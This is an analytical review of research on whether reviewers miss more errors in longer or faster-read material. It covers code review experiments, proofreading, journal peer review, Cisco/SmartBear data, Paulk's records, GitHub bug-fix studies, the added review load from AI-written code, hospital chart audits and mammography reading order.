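Detection fell from 59% in the small change to 35% in the large ones. Each change contained different defects, so those in the small change might have been easier to find. To check this, the researchers planted the same kind of defect in the small change and in two places in the large change A. Each time, the code passed two values to a function in the wrong order. Of the 50 reviewers, 38 (76%) found the swap in the small change. In change A, 19 (38%) found one swap and 16 (32%) found the other. Twenty reviewers found the swap in the small change but missed the one in change A that 19 people found, and only one reviewer did the opposite.

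The same people missed far more defects of the same kind in a larger change, but it is less clear that the length itself was the cause. Reviewers read change B more than twice as fast as the small change, and change A more than five times as fast. If the random-search formula is set to give 59% at the pace of the small change, it predicts 31% for change B. The actual figure was 35%, so faster reading could explain the entire drop for change B.

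For change A, the formula predicts only 15%, and reviewers did far better than that. One likely reason is that change A included a lot of code that had been moved but not rewritten, which takes less reading. Change A had twice as many lines as change B but simpler logic, and reviewers found the same share of the defects in both. The number of lines is evidently a crude measure of how much work a change takes to review. Baum and colleagues name greater mental load, faster reading and lower motivation as possible reasons for the drop but don't choose between them.

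The experiment also gives a little evidence about reviewer load. Reviewers spent 30 minutes on the first large change they saw and 21 on the second, and the average number of defects they found fell from 3.7 to 3.0. Changes A and B were shown in random order, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the decline. Reviewers found at least as many defects per minute in the second review as in the first, so their patience seems to have declined before their skill did. They found the swapped information in change A about as easily whether they reviewed that change first or second.

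Two things make the comparison between small and large changes less certain. The small change always came first, because it doubled as a warm-up. People were freshest then, but they were also still learning to use the review tool and knew nothing about the program, so the bias could go either way. Also, only 50 of the 92 people who submitted the small review finished all three, and those who dropped out tended to have done worse on the small change. The 35% figure therefore comes from the more capable and persistent reviewers, and the full group would probably have found less.

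A group from one software company took part under supervision, one at a time in a quiet room. They found 43% of the defects across the reviews, compared with 36% for people who took part online, but they found fewer per hour (8.8 against 10.4). Working more slowly could explain both differences.

### Proofreading

Proofreading looks like an ideal way to study the effect of length. Texts are easy to cut to any size, typing errors are easy to plant, and anyone who can read can take part. A good experiment would give some people two pages and others forty, with the same number of errors and the same amount of time per page. Such experiments are scarce because most researchers who use proofreading tasks are studying something else.

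*What impacts success in proofreading?* (Vitello, 2022) reviews 26 experiments that compare proofreading on screen with proofreading on paper. Their texts range from about 200 words to more than 1,500, but comparing the studies wouldn't isolate the effect of length because they also differ in time allowed and error density. The recent studies mostly gave people two to four minutes per text, and many older ones gave them 10 to 50. The planted errors ranged from one every 15 words to one every 170. In most of the timed studies, people also didn't have to finish the text, so they could miss an error on the last page because they hadn't read that far.

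Mouthaan and Vitello (2022), in a companion review of the same title, look at how the appearance and wording of a text affect proofreading. They found so few proofreading studies that they drew on readability research. The length they discuss is line length. They tentatively suggest that organisations send proofreaders shorter sections of difficult material and allow more time for it, but the studies they review did not test the effect of document length.

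The review is more useful on which kinds of error readers miss. Readers tend to overlook a wrong word that sounds like the right one, such as "to" for "too". They also skim common words and words they can guess from the context, so they miss errors in those words more easily. Proofreaders generally find misspellings more easily than errors of grammar or meaning, because they can catch most misspellings by looking at one word. To notice an error of grammar or meaning, they have to combine several words or sentences, and sometimes remember earlier parts of the text.

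Ahr's old experiment comes closest to a test of early against late errors. It used only typing errors: a missing letter ("yor" for "your"), two letters in the wrong order, or one wrong letter. Students read 15 pages during a class period and could not reread them. In the first ten pages, each of six groups of 36 students had a different number of errors per five pages, from 6 to 120. For the last five pages, Ahr split every group into thirds and gave one third 6 errors, one third 30 and one third 120. The table shows the detection rate at these three densities, with the last column averaged over the six original groups.

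| Errors per five pages | Pages 1–5 | Pages 6–10 | Pages 11–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 69% | 73% | 75% |
| 30 | 84% | 88% | 74% |
| 120 | 81% | 77% | 80% |

Detection does not decline steadily from left to right, and at the lowest density it rises slightly. In the middle row it drops from 88% to 74%, but the two figures come from largely different readers, and Ahr placed the errors at random, so the last pages may have contained harder ones. Averaged over all six densities, students found 79% of the errors in the first five pages and the same share in the next five.

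This is a much better result for late errors than the one in the code experiment, although 15 pages of prose take longer to check than the first four files of a short code change. The task may explain the difference. Someone proofreading a text once from beginning to end looks at every line and can often spot a wrong letter at a glance. A code reviewer decides how deeply to examine each file, and can skim the last one and still feel they have read it. Ahr didn't record reading times, so we can't check whether the students sped up. A class period is also short compared with a proofreader's working day, and the students knew that the text contained errors.

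The number of false alarms depended little on how many errors the text contained. Students whose text had the fewest errors and students whose text had the most both marked an average of about five correct words as wrong in the first ten pages. False alarms therefore made up more than a third of the marks in the text with 12 real errors, but under 3% in the text with 240. A larger share of a reviewer's reports can be false alarms when the work has fewer errors, even if the reviewer is just as careful. The number of false alarms also did not rise or fall consistently with the detection rate, so the groups that caught more errors were not simply quicker to mark any word as wrong.

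### Journal manuscripts and spreadsheets

Medical journals have tested their own reviewers by sending them faulty papers. For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn took a paper that a journal had already accepted and added eight weaknesses. They sent it to 420 reviewers, and the 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. Hiding the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports made no clear difference to how many weaknesses they commented on.

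In *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998) wrote a fictitious manuscript about a migraine drug trial and put 10 major and 13 minor errors in it. The 203 reviewers who returned a report found about a third of the major errors. Two-thirds of the reviewers failed to notice that the results did not support the conclusions. In *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 reviewers three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. Before any training, reviewers found an average of 2.6 major errors in the first paper. Short training courses helped only slightly.

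Reviewers reported between a quarter and a third of the serious errors in these papers. They may have noticed more, because a journal reviewer's job is to advise the editor, and someone who has found two fatal flaws has little reason to list seven others. But many reviewers evidently didn't see the problems at all. If reviewers generally stopped after finding enough to reject the paper, those who recommended acceptance would have had the most reason to keep looking, yet in the migraine experiment they found only 17% of the major errors, compared with 39% for those who recommended rejection.

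In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) gave 60 students a spreadsheet with planted errors. Students working alone found 63% of the errors, and groups of three found 83%. If three people each found a random 63%, together they would find 95%, so the students probably tended to miss the same errors or lost some of their finds when they met as a group. This fits the suggestion from laboratory studies that some misses aren't due to chance and that another look by a similar reader won't correct them.

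These experiments show that people can miss most of the serious errors in a document of ordinary length, but none of the researchers varied the length, so the misses can't be attributed to it. Reviewers might have missed just as many flaws in a two-page version of the migraine manuscript. Many of the flaws concerned the design of the study, and a reviewer who doesn't know why a method is wrong won't spot the problem in a short paper either. Length also can't be credited with the gap between the journal reviewers and the spreadsheet checkers, because the two groups were looking for very different things and had different instructions.

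### Which errors suffer most

The best clue is in the experiment by Baum and colleagues, who separated local defects, visible in one place, from delocalized ones. Their averages give these detection rates:

| | Small change | Large changes |
|---|---|---|
| Local defects | 50% | 38% |
| Delocalized defects | 76% | 27% |

Local defects were somewhat harder to find in the large changes, and delocalized ones were far harder. The size of the second drop is unreliable because the small change contained only one delocalized defect, the swap of "from" and "to". That change was only 31 lines long, so both halves of the mismatch fit on one screen. Still, reviewers found swaps half as often in the large changes, where they had to connect pieces of code that were much further apart.

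A shortage of working memory should produce this pattern, and Baum and colleagues tested that explanation directly. At the end of the experiment, 45 of the reviewers took a test in which they had to remember letters while doing sums. The correlation between their scores and the number of delocalized defects they found was 0.24, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For local defects, it was about zero. Some people with high scores found few delocalized defects, but hardly anyone with a low score found many. A good memory seems to help people find these defects, but it doesn't seem to be enough on its own.

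However, finding defects correlated more strongly with review time than with working memory. The correlation with review time was 0.44 for delocalized defects and 0.28 for local ones. If large changes are hard to review because they overload working memory, people with less of it should have had the biggest drop in performance between the small change and the large ones. The researchers found no reliable difference, but with 45 people, most of whom scored near the top of the memory test, they could easily have missed one. The evidence links working memory to finding delocalized defects, but it doesn't show that memory is why large changes get worse reviews.

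If distance is the trouble, putting related pieces of code next to each other should help. Baum and colleagues also tested this by showing each reviewer two large changes, one in an order that their theory rated as good and the other in a worse order. The median reviewer found 10.1 defects an hour with the better order and 7.0 with the worse one, but the averages were almost equal, and results varied so much from person to person that chance could easily explain the gap. More reviewers said that the worse order was more complicated, by 26 to 13.

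The effect of position may follow a similar rule. The corner-case defect that reviewers so often missed in the last file also required a comparison, between a comment and the code a few lines below it. Reviewers hardly needed to remember anything, but they did need to read both carefully, so they probably miss a defect like this more often when they start to skim. They can still find the missing break with some skimming, since a programmer in the habit of looking for it needs only a glance, but the experiment doesn't rule out a sizeable effect of position there too.

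Detection of typing errors declined least over Ahr's 15 pages. Between the first five pages and the last five, it fell from 89% to 87% for wrong letters, from 82% to 81% for letters in the wrong order, and from 76% to 72% for missing letters, which were the hardest to see. These differences are small enough to ignore for most purposes, and they are subject to the same uncertainty about which errors were on which pages.

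Readers of long work seem most likely to miss errors that they have to find by comparing parts of it, especially parts that are far apart, and less likely to miss errors visible in a single word or a familiar pattern, provided they get to them. The evidence for this difference is thin. It comes from a few dozen defects and typing errors in two or three experiments, and the code experiments did not control how fast people read. For prose, the most important evidence is missing altogether. An experiment could settle much of the question by planting the same contradictions in reports of 5, 20 and 80 pages, varying the distance between the contradictory statements, and giving every reader the same time per page.

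## Records of working code review

In the experiments with planted defects, small groups of people reviewed programs they had never seen. Companies and open-source projects have records of millions of real reviews by people who know the program. These records don't directly give a detection rate, so researchers use substitutes such as defects found per line, comments per file or later bug fixes. These measures can all vary with the size of a change even if people review large and small changes equally well.

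### The Cisco study

Much of the advice on how much code to review at once comes from a 2006 study at Cisco Systems by SmartBear, a company that sells code review software. Fifty developers on three continents, working on Cisco's MeetingPlace software for audio and video meetings, used SmartBear's product to review every change before it joined the shared code. SmartBear's own summary, *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, published by AgileConnection, reports 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines of code over ten months.

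SmartBear recommended that reviewers look at no more than 200 lines of code at once (400 at most), go no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and stop after about an hour. The first two limits come from charts showing that reviewers found far fewer errors per line in reviews of more than 200 lines and in fast reviews. SmartBear treated the number of errors found per line as a measure of how effective the reviewer was.

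SmartBear derived the third limit from the other two. It argued that if nobody should review more than 400 lines at once or go faster than 400 lines an hour, nobody should review for more than an hour. This doesn't follow, because someone who spends two hours on 400 lines keeps within both limits. SmartBear also cites other research in which performance starts to drop after 60 to 90 minutes of concentrated work. There may well be such a limit, but SmartBear's calculation isn't evidence for it.

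The defect counts also come from far fewer than 2,500 reviews. According to *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a commentary on the full report, SmartBear didn't fully trust the defects in its database, so it picked 300 reviews at random and counted defects by reading the discussions. A defect was any change to the code that would not have happened without the review, so a better variable name could count as much as a serious bug. Nobody found a defect in 61% of these reviews, so all the defects in the sample came from fewer than 120 reviews.

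### Dividing by length

If a reviewer finds three defects in a change of 200 lines and three in a change of 1,000 lines, found-error density falls by four-fifths, but the detection rate may not fall at all:

| | 200 lines | 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 3 | 3 |
| Found-error density (per 1,000 lines) | 15 | 3 |
| Detection rate if there are 20 defects per 1,000 lines | 75% | 15% |
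| Detection rate if each change has 4 defects | 75% | 75% |

SmartBear assumed that longer changes contain proportionally more defects. This is reasonable if all the changes are new code, but less so if the large ones mostly move or rename existing code. SmartBear expects at least 50 defects per 1,000 lines in new code and perhaps 20 to 30 in mature code, so large changes could have a much lower defect density if they contain more mature code.

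A curve like this also has no natural threshold. If reviewers find three defects in every change, defect density halves from 100 to 200 lines, again by 400, and again by 800. On a chart, the curve looks steep on the left and flat on the right, and where it seems to bend depends on the scale of the axes. SmartBear nevertheless wrote that its data show "exactly where the boundary is".

The limit on speed has a similar problem. SmartBear's evidence for it is that defect density was below average in 87% of reviews faster than 450 lines an hour. Roughly the same pattern would appear if reviewers found the same number of defects per hour however fast they read. SmartBear reports that reviewers found about 15 defects an hour and that the average density was 32 per 1,000 lines. At a constant 15 defects an hour, density would fall below that average at speeds above 469 lines an hour.

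Fast reviewers would still miss a larger share of the defects in that case, provided the code they hurried through had as many defects per line as the rest. But people may review code faster when it is simple or already in good shape. Discussing a defect also takes time, so finding more defects makes a review slower.

SmartBear found that defect density fell as reviews got larger, which is hard to reconcile with two of its other findings. According to the commentary, reviewers found about the same number of defects per hour in small and large reviews, and their speed had no clear relation to size. Density equals defects per hour divided by lines per hour, so if neither depends on size, density shouldn't either. The likely explanation is that some very short reviews had unusually high hourly defect rates, as SmartBear acknowledges. For example, one defect in a two-minute review counts as 30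 an hour. Much of the drop in density may therefore come from the arithmetic of very short reviews rather than from people losing concentration in long ones.

SmartBear also interpreted low density in two opposite ways. In about 15% of the reviews, the author had added explanatory notes for the reviewers, and reviewers found hardly any defects. SmartBear considered whether the notes had made reviewers less critical, but after reading 300 of these reviews, it concluded that the authors had found their own mistakes while writing the notes. If so, low density can be a sign of clean code, and SmartBear did not rule out that explanation for large changes.

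A newer figure, for pull requests (changes that developers propose on GitHub and similar sites), seems to confirm the Cisco range. The online textbook *Modern Code Review* reports that, across 212,687 pull requests from 82 open-source projects, pull requests of 200 to 400 lines contained 66% to 75% of all detected defects. It attributes this figure to *From Assessment to Enhancement of Pull Requests at Scale*, a 2025 conference paper by Mariotto, Adriano and colleagues on using language models to align code reviews with developers' skills.

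As the textbook states it, this figure is a share of the defects found, not a detection rate. If 70% of the code under review is in pull requests of 200 to 400 lines, reviewers who catch half of the defects in pull requests of every size will make about 70% of their finds in that range. Reviewers could also find fewer defects in larger pull requests just because such pull requests are rarer. The figure is surprising, too, because changes are often much smaller than 200 lines. The textbook itself gives a median of 24 lines at Google. So the figure doesn't support a limit of 400 lines, and it shouldn't count as independent confirmation of SmartBear's advice.

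The Cisco data can't show that detection gets worse at 200 lines, at 400 lines or after an hour. Small changes may still be a good idea, because reviewers in the experiment by Baum and colleagues found a smaller share of the defects in large changes.

### Records that come closer to a detection rate

*An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality* (Paulk, 2005) uses a better measure. Paulk analysed records from the Personal Software Process, a training course in which programmers write ten programs and log their time and defects. From the seventh program on, they review their own design and then their code before compiling it. Compiling and testing reveal many of the defects that the reviews missed. Paulk could therefore take the defects known to have been present at each review and calculate what share the review caught. This share is close to a detection rate, but probably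 somewhat too high because it leaves out defects that nobody found.

The course recommends reviewing no more than 200 lines an hour, but most participants went faster. Paulk also had records from a professional project with very high quality standards, where teams inspected each other's code and the recommended limit was 250 lines an hour. The table gives the average share of defects caught, with a range where the result depended on whether he included outliers.

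| | Faster than recommended | At the recommended rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code reviews, programs in C | 42% | 52–53% |
| Code reviews, programs in C++ | 44% | 53–55% |
| Design reviews, programs in C | 48% | 67% |
| Design reviews, programs in C++ | 50% | 57–60% |
| Team inspections, professional project | 72% | 61% |

In the course, slower reviewers caught about ten percentage points more of the code defects. Chance could explain the gap for design reviews in C++, but not the other three gaps. The participants chose their own pace, so the slower ones may simply have been more careful programmers. Paulk therefore adjusted for program size, coding time and ability, measuring ability by the number of defects each person had left for testing in the first three programs. After this adjustment, each extra hour per 1,000 lines was associated with a detection rate two to four points higher. Slowing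 down from 400 lines an hour to 200 takes two and a half extra hours per 1,000 lines, so it would add 5 to 10 points.

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, confirmed the link with further models of 371 and 246 programs from the course. Review rate still mattered after they accounted for developer ability and other features of how people worked. Both analyses use records from the same course, so their results aren't independent.

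Keeping to the recommended code review rate, though, explained less than 3% of the variation in the share of defects caught. Paulk found no speed at which performance clearly changed, and suggested that each person might need to work out their own best rate. Both Paulk and SmartBear favour slower reviews, but SmartBear sets fixed limits.

In the professional project, the fast inspections did better, although a gap of this size could be due to chance. Each of Paulk's 162 inspections involved a team, mostly of four to eight people, who prepared beforehand. One person's haste probably matters less when several others have read the same code. The project also had many other checks, which Paulk suggests could make up for a weakness in any one of them. In a smaller professional project with 15 modules, however, slower reviews and inspections caught more in three of four comparisons, and the data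 for the fourth were too noisy to tell.

Paulk's records also allow a rough test of length with review rate held constant, which the Cisco study doesn't provide. Program size made no clear difference to the share of code defects caught, either in the course or in the two professional projects. For the course, his estimates imply that a program 300 lines longer would have a detection rate between two percentage points lower and one point higher, depending on the data set, with a margin of error of about eight or nine points. These results fit the idea that people miss more in long changes mainly because they read them faster.

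But this is weak evidence about very long changes. The course programs were exercises, and only two modules in the smaller professional project were large, at 817 and 1,154 lines. The course participants also reviewed code they had just written. They already knew how its distant parts fitted together, which a colleague would have to work out, so they may have been less likely to struggle with length. On the other hand, someone who misunderstood the task while writing the program will probably still misunderstand it during the review.

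### What reviewers comment on

Studies of more recent code review rely mostly on reviewers' comments. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, by Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, reports that only about 15% of review comments at Microsoft point to a possible defect, while at least half concern how easy the code will be to maintain. The number of comments is therefore a poor guide to how many bugs reviewers catch.

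Microsoft researchers also estimated what share of review comments are useful to the author of a change. They labelled a sample of comments as useful or not and trained a program to classify the rest. The program relied most on whether the author later changed the code within a line of the comment. It classified about two-thirds of nearly 1.5 million comments as useful. The share fell as the number of files in a change rose, but Czerwonka and colleagues say the decrease is noticeable only from about 20 files.

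The useful share is closer to precision than to a detection rate. A reviewer who leaves two good comments on a 40-file change scores 100%, even if they missed 50 bugs. A lower share in large changes means that more of the reviewers' comments were unnecessary questions or false alarms, perhaps because they found the change hard to follow. They may also have missed more defects, but the useful share doesn't count those.

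Reviewers' familiarity with the code mattered more than the number of files. Code authors found only 33% of comments useful when the reviewer was seeing that part of the program for the first time, but about 67% by the reviewer's third time. Familiarity could also explain part of the apparent effect of size, since a change with 30 files is more likely than one with three to include code the reviewer has never seen.

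Before running their experiment, Fregnan and colleagues analysed 219,476 GitHub pull requests from 138 popular Java projects and found that files earlier in the list received more comments. They adjusted for the number of lines added and deleted, the number of people commenting, and whether a file contained tests, because test files tend to come last in alphabetical order and get fewer comments regardless of position. They also excluded comments by bots and counted only the first comment in each discussion, so that one long argument would not distort the result.

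Reviewers probably left fewer comments on later files because they paid less attention to them. The later files could have had fewer problems, but there is little reason to expect better code in files whose names come later in the alphabet. The same study's experiment also supports the attention explanation, since people more often missed one of two planted defects when its file came last.

### Later bug fixes

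Another approach is to see which files need a bug fix after review. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) does this on a much larger scale. Rahman and colleagues, a different group from the one that studied AI agents, collected 330,343 pull requests from 182 GitHub projects in five programming languages. Each pull request changed at least two files, and maintainers had merged it (accepted it into the program). The researchers counted a file as having a latent bug, one that the review had probably missed, if the next pull request that changed the file included a bug fix to it. They identified bug fixes by words such as "bug", "fix", "error" and "crash" in developers' descriptions of their changes.

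| Files | Share with a bug fix in the next change |
|---|---|
| First in the list | 56.7% |
| Thirtieth in the list | 61.5% |
| In pull requests of 2–3 files | over 60% |
| In pull requests of 10 files | 35.1% |
| In pull requests of more than 20 files | over 59% |

The effect of position is tiny. The correlation between position and later bug fixes was only 0.022, so position accounted for less than a tenth of 1% of the variation. With 756,814 files, even a very small difference is statistically significant. The comparison also mixes position with length, because only pull requests with at least 30 files have a thirtieth file. The researchers used alphabetical order as the position, but only 42% of the 1,355 developers in their earlier survey said they reviewed files in that order. If many reviewers start elsewhere, the true effect of reading a file last could be larger than these figures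 suggest.

Later bug fixes are a weak measure of what reviewers miss. Rahman and colleagues checked a sample of 384 descriptions by hand and found that their keywords identified bug fixes well. Linking a fix to the previous review is harder. The bug may have been in the file for years before that review, or developers may have fixed something that became a problem only when requirements changed. More than half of the files counted as having a latent bug, and reviewers are unlikely to have missed a bug in that many.

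The figures also cover only files that someone changed again, which leaves out files that never needed another change and files with bugs that nobody has noticed. Even a complete record of later fixes would give only the number of defects that reviewers missed, not the share. Files with complicated code have more defects to begin with, so more will remain after review even if reviewers catch the usual share. Rahman and colleagues did not adjust for how complex the files were or how often developers changed them.

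These weaknesses matter for the study's most surprising result, that very small pull requests did not look safest. Rahman and colleagues suggest that reviewers of a very small change may see too little of the surrounding program to judge it, and Microsoft's figures on familiarity make this plausible. But developers also tend to repair a troublesome file through a series of small changes, so each one has a good chance of being followed by another bug fix, however good the review was. The researchers also measured size by the number of files, and a change to two files can run to thousands of lines.

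The low figure for ten files should also be treated with caution. The overall association between size and later bug fixes was weak (Cramér's V was 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1), which would be impossible if ten-file pull requests contained more than about 4% of the files. With such a small share, a few projects with unusual habits might account for much of the dip. Rahman and colleagues say that teams should not aim for exactly ten files.

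Their results on comments are easier to interpret. Each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that any particular file received a comment by about 8.7%. Over ten additional files, the odds fall by about 60%. If a file in a two-file pull request has a one in three chance of a comment, a file in a twelve-file pull request has about a one in six chance.

Reviewers in this example still comment on more files in the larger pull request, two on average instead of 0.7. Some of the decline for each file may be harmless, since a reviewer who sees the same problem in ten files may mention it only once. But the decline is also what we'd expect if reviewers have limited time or patience for each pull request.

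Files that later needed a bug fix had 17% higher odds of having received a comment. Rahman and colleagues take this as evidence of a gap between visible attention and effective review. They are right in the sense that a file with many comments isn't necessarily safe, but the result doesn't show that comments fail to prevent bugs. Reviewers probably comment most on difficult code, which would have had even more bugs without the review.

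### How AI-written code adds to the load

AI coding tools can increase both the length of each change and the total load on reviewers. *We 3.5x'd Our Pull Requests with AI* reports that the average pull request at one company grew from 232 lines to 817, and the median from 66 to 210. The share that the company classed as big or large rose from 13% to 33%. The rise in the median shows that the growth wasn't limited to a few enormous changes. The article cites the Cisco study as evidence that reviewers overlook more when a change exceeds 200 lines, so that part of its argument has the weaknesses described above.

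Open-source projects seem to have changed less. In *Does PR size actually matter?*, Gilboy looked at a year of pull requests from more than 200 leading projects and found that most were still small, even though coding agents can produce very large ones. Gilboy was writing for Sourcery, which sells AI code review. Both findings could be right, because a company can adopt coding agents across its whole staff at once, while volunteers on an open-source project may refuse a change that is too long to read.

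Academic studies measure what happens to AI-written changes more than how well people review them. *Modern Code Review* describes an analysis by Watanabe and colleagues (2025) of 567 pull requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had written for open-source projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, and nearly 55% were merged without further modification. A high acceptance rate could mean that the code was good or that people barely read it.

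The textbook also summarises a 2025 study by He and colleagues of projects that adopted Cursor, another AI coding tool. Developers produced code faster for a while, but the code's complexity rose by 41% and warnings from automatic checking tools rose by 30%, and both increases lasted. If this is typical, reviewers have more code to check, and it is harder to understand. Both studies used tools from 2025 or earlier, and current models may write better code.

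Reviewers can respond to the extra code by spending more time or by reading faster. Czerwonka and colleagues report that developers spend an average of six hours a week reviewing code. If changes became 3.5 times as long, as at the company above, and reviewers kept the same pace, this would rise to 21 hours. If the number of changes also rose by a quarter, it would rise to 26 hours. In Kerner's survey, half of the respondents reported that the number of changes per developer had risen by at least a quarter.

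Few teams can spare half the working week for review. If reviewers kept to six hours a week and still covered everything, someone who used to read 200 lines an hour would have to read 700, even if the number of changes didn't rise. Paulk's estimates suggest that this would lower the detection rate by 7 to 14 percentage points, for instance from 53% to between 39% and 46%. The random-search formula predicts a drop to 19%. Paulk's figures come from people checking their own short programs, so the loss could well be larger for people reviewing long changes that an AI agent wrote.

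## Chart audits, medical screening and inspectors' workloads

In code review, a larger change usually means both faster reading and a heavier workload. The effects of size, speed and workload are easier to separate in medical screening, because all mammograms (X-rays of the breast) are about the same size and researchers can see what happens as a reader works through more of them. Auditing patients' records is more like reviewing a long document, but it is hard to know whether the auditor is right.

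### Two doctors, one record

In a chart audit, a reviewer reads a patient's record and looks for errors in the care or harm that the care caused. There is rarely a list of true errors, so a reviewer's judgment that a doctor ordered a scan too late, for example, can usually be checked only against another reviewer's opinion. Researchers therefore measure how well reviewers agree. High agreement doesn't show that reviewers detect most errors, since two reviewers can overlook the same drug error. But if two reviewers often disagree about whether a record contains an error, at least one of them must often be wrong.

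Bion, Aldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in weekend and weekday care quality of emergency medical admissions*, examined whether English hospitals give worse care at weekends and found no sign that they do. Seventy-nine senior doctors read the records of 4,000 emergency admissions and reported at least one error in a quarter of them. For 800 of the records, a second doctor, chosen at random, repeated the review.

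The reliability of the error counts was 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1, which means that differences between records accounted for less than 3% of the variation in the counts. The rest came from differences between doctors and from chance. For errors of assessment and diagnosis, the most common kind, reliability was 0.003. Doctors also rated each patient's care on a five-point scale, and their agreement on these ratings was 0.105. The figures are low partly because most records had no reported errors, which left little difference between records for reviewers to agree about. Even so, Bion and colleagues could learn almost nothing from one doctor's error count for one patient.

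They only needed averages for groups of patients, and averages are more reliable. If a single review has reliability r, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over k records as

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.026, the reliability of an average is about 0.57 over 50 records and about 0.84 over 200. Averaging cancels out random disagreement but can't recover errors that nearly all reviewers overlook, so a hospital's average error count can be very reliable and still far too low.

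In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012) had 30 physicians review the same 319 cases in which a patient had fared badly after leaving hospital. The physicians judged whether medical care was the cause, which would make the case an adverse event. One physician blamed care in 7% of the cases and another in 68%. All 30 agreed on only seven cases, and they blamed care in none of those. The median kappa for pairs of physicians was 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Neither the physicians' experience nor their attitudes to patient safety predicted who would be strict.

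Forster and colleagues also estimated each physician's accuracy without knowing the right answers. They used latent class analysis, which finds the accuracies that best fit the pattern of agreement among the physicians. By this estimate, individual physicians identified between 6% and 93% of the true adverse events. These figures assume that the physicians err independently. If most of them share a mistaken belief, the method will count the mistake as the truth.

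On the same assumption, a few extra opinions help a lot. The average physician in the study recognised 64% of adverse events and wrongly flagged 17% of the other cases, and a little under half of all cases were adverse events. If two such physicians both call a case an adverse event, the probability that they are right is about 93%. If three physicians all agree that it is one, the probability is about 98%.

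The physicians rated case summaries, so they did not have to search a full hospital record for the relevant facts. Their disagreement must have come mostly from differences in judgement, which shortening the material would not fix. Poor agreement on long records is therefore not enough to show that length is the cause.

### Twenty minutes per record

Many hospitals audit charts with the Global Trigger Tool, a method from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, an American non-profit. Reviewers look for triggers rather than reading everything. Triggers are clues that something may have gone wrong, such as a sharp rise in white blood cells or the use of restraints. *Using the Global Trigger Tool in surgical and neurosurgical patients* (Brösterhaus, Hammer and colleagues, 2022) describes how three departments in German university hospitals introduced the method.

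Each department drew a random sample of 40 records of adult patients who had stayed more than a day. Two primary reviewers, who could be doctors, nurses or medical students, separately screened each record for 48 triggers in general surgery and 59 in neurosurgery. They had at most 20 minutes per record. When a reviewer found a trigger, they read that part of the record closely to decide whether the patient had been harmed. A physician who had not screened the records then confirmed or rejected each reported harm and graded it, from temporary harm that needed treatment up to death. The three departments identified 53 adverse events, and the reviewers said other methods would have missed most of them.

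The reviewers timed themselves with stopwatches, which they found useful because they were often tempted to read a record in full. They still sometimes needed more than 20 minutes, especially when they were new to the method or the record was long.

Under a strict time limit, reviewers would miss a larger share of the triggers in long records. Suppose they can find 80% of the triggers in a 50-page record in 20 minutes. If they searched at random, the formula from search theory would give a detection rate of 33% for a 200-page record and 18% for a 400-page one. The real drop is probably smaller, because a reviewer looking for information about white blood cells can go straight to the laboratory results, and some departments rearranged the list of triggers to follow the order of their records. The second reviewer, who has the same 20 minutes, will also catch some of what the first one missed.

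Hospitals use the tool to estimate how often patients come to harm, so they can tolerate missing some cases as long as the share they miss stays the same. If records get longer and the limit doesn't change, measured harm could fall even though patients are no safer. The limit also means reviewers give the least attention per page to the records of patients with the longest stays, who have had the most time to come to harm.

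There is almost no direct evidence on whether auditors miss a larger share of errors in longer charts, and no one seems to have measured how large this effect is. Brösterhaus and colleagues report that long records took more time, but not whether reviewers missed more in them. Bion and colleagues gave reviewers only the first seven days of each stay, and the median stay was two days, so their study included few very long records. Many researchers don't report reading times. Madden, Lydon and colleagues (2018), in *Potential value of patient record review to assess and improve patient safety*, found 15 studies of record review in general practice. Three gave the time per record, which averaged 5.3 minutes, and six reported how well reviewers agreed.

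### Reading the batch backwards

The evidence on reviewers' workloads is much better. In England's breast screening programme, two trained readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to call her back for more tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a group decides. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, the protocol for a large trial, explains that readers get the images in batches of 30 to 50 women and usually read a batch without a break.

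Both readers normally go through the women in a batch in the same order. If their attention fades, as radar operators' did in wartime studies, both will perform worst on the women at the end. The researchers proposed having the second reader go through the batch backwards, so that the second reader would see those women first.

*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports a year-long trial at 46 screening centres, covering 1.19 million women and 360 readers. Software randomly assigned each of about 37,700 batches to be read by the first and second readers in the same order or in opposite orders.

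| | Opposite orders | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Women with a cancer found | 0.88% | 0.87% |
| Women called back for tests | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Women on whom the readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% |

Reversing the order made no detectable difference to any of these measures. The first row, which medical papers call the cancer detection rate, gives the number of cancers found per woman screened, not the share of cancers present that readers found. But in a randomised trial of this size, the two groups should have had almost the same number of cancers, so a real change in the share found would have shown up in this row.

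The researchers had hoped to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women. The 95% confidence interval, from one fewer per 5,000 to one more per 2,500, excludes that benefit. They also found no effect among the first and last five women in a batch, where it should have been largest, or in batches that readers began later in the day. At 30 of the 46 centres, the second reader could see the first reader's decision, which might have hidden a difference, but the result was the same at the 16 centres that concealed the decision.

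The researchers also checked whether individual readers got worse over the course of a batch, since the remedy could have failed even if they did. The odds that the first reader would find a cancer were practically the same for the 40th woman as for the first (odds ratio 0.99, 95% interval 0.93 to 1.05), but the share of women that the reader wanted to call back fell from 6.4% to 4.6%. Since readers found about as many cancers, most of the drop must have been in false alarms.

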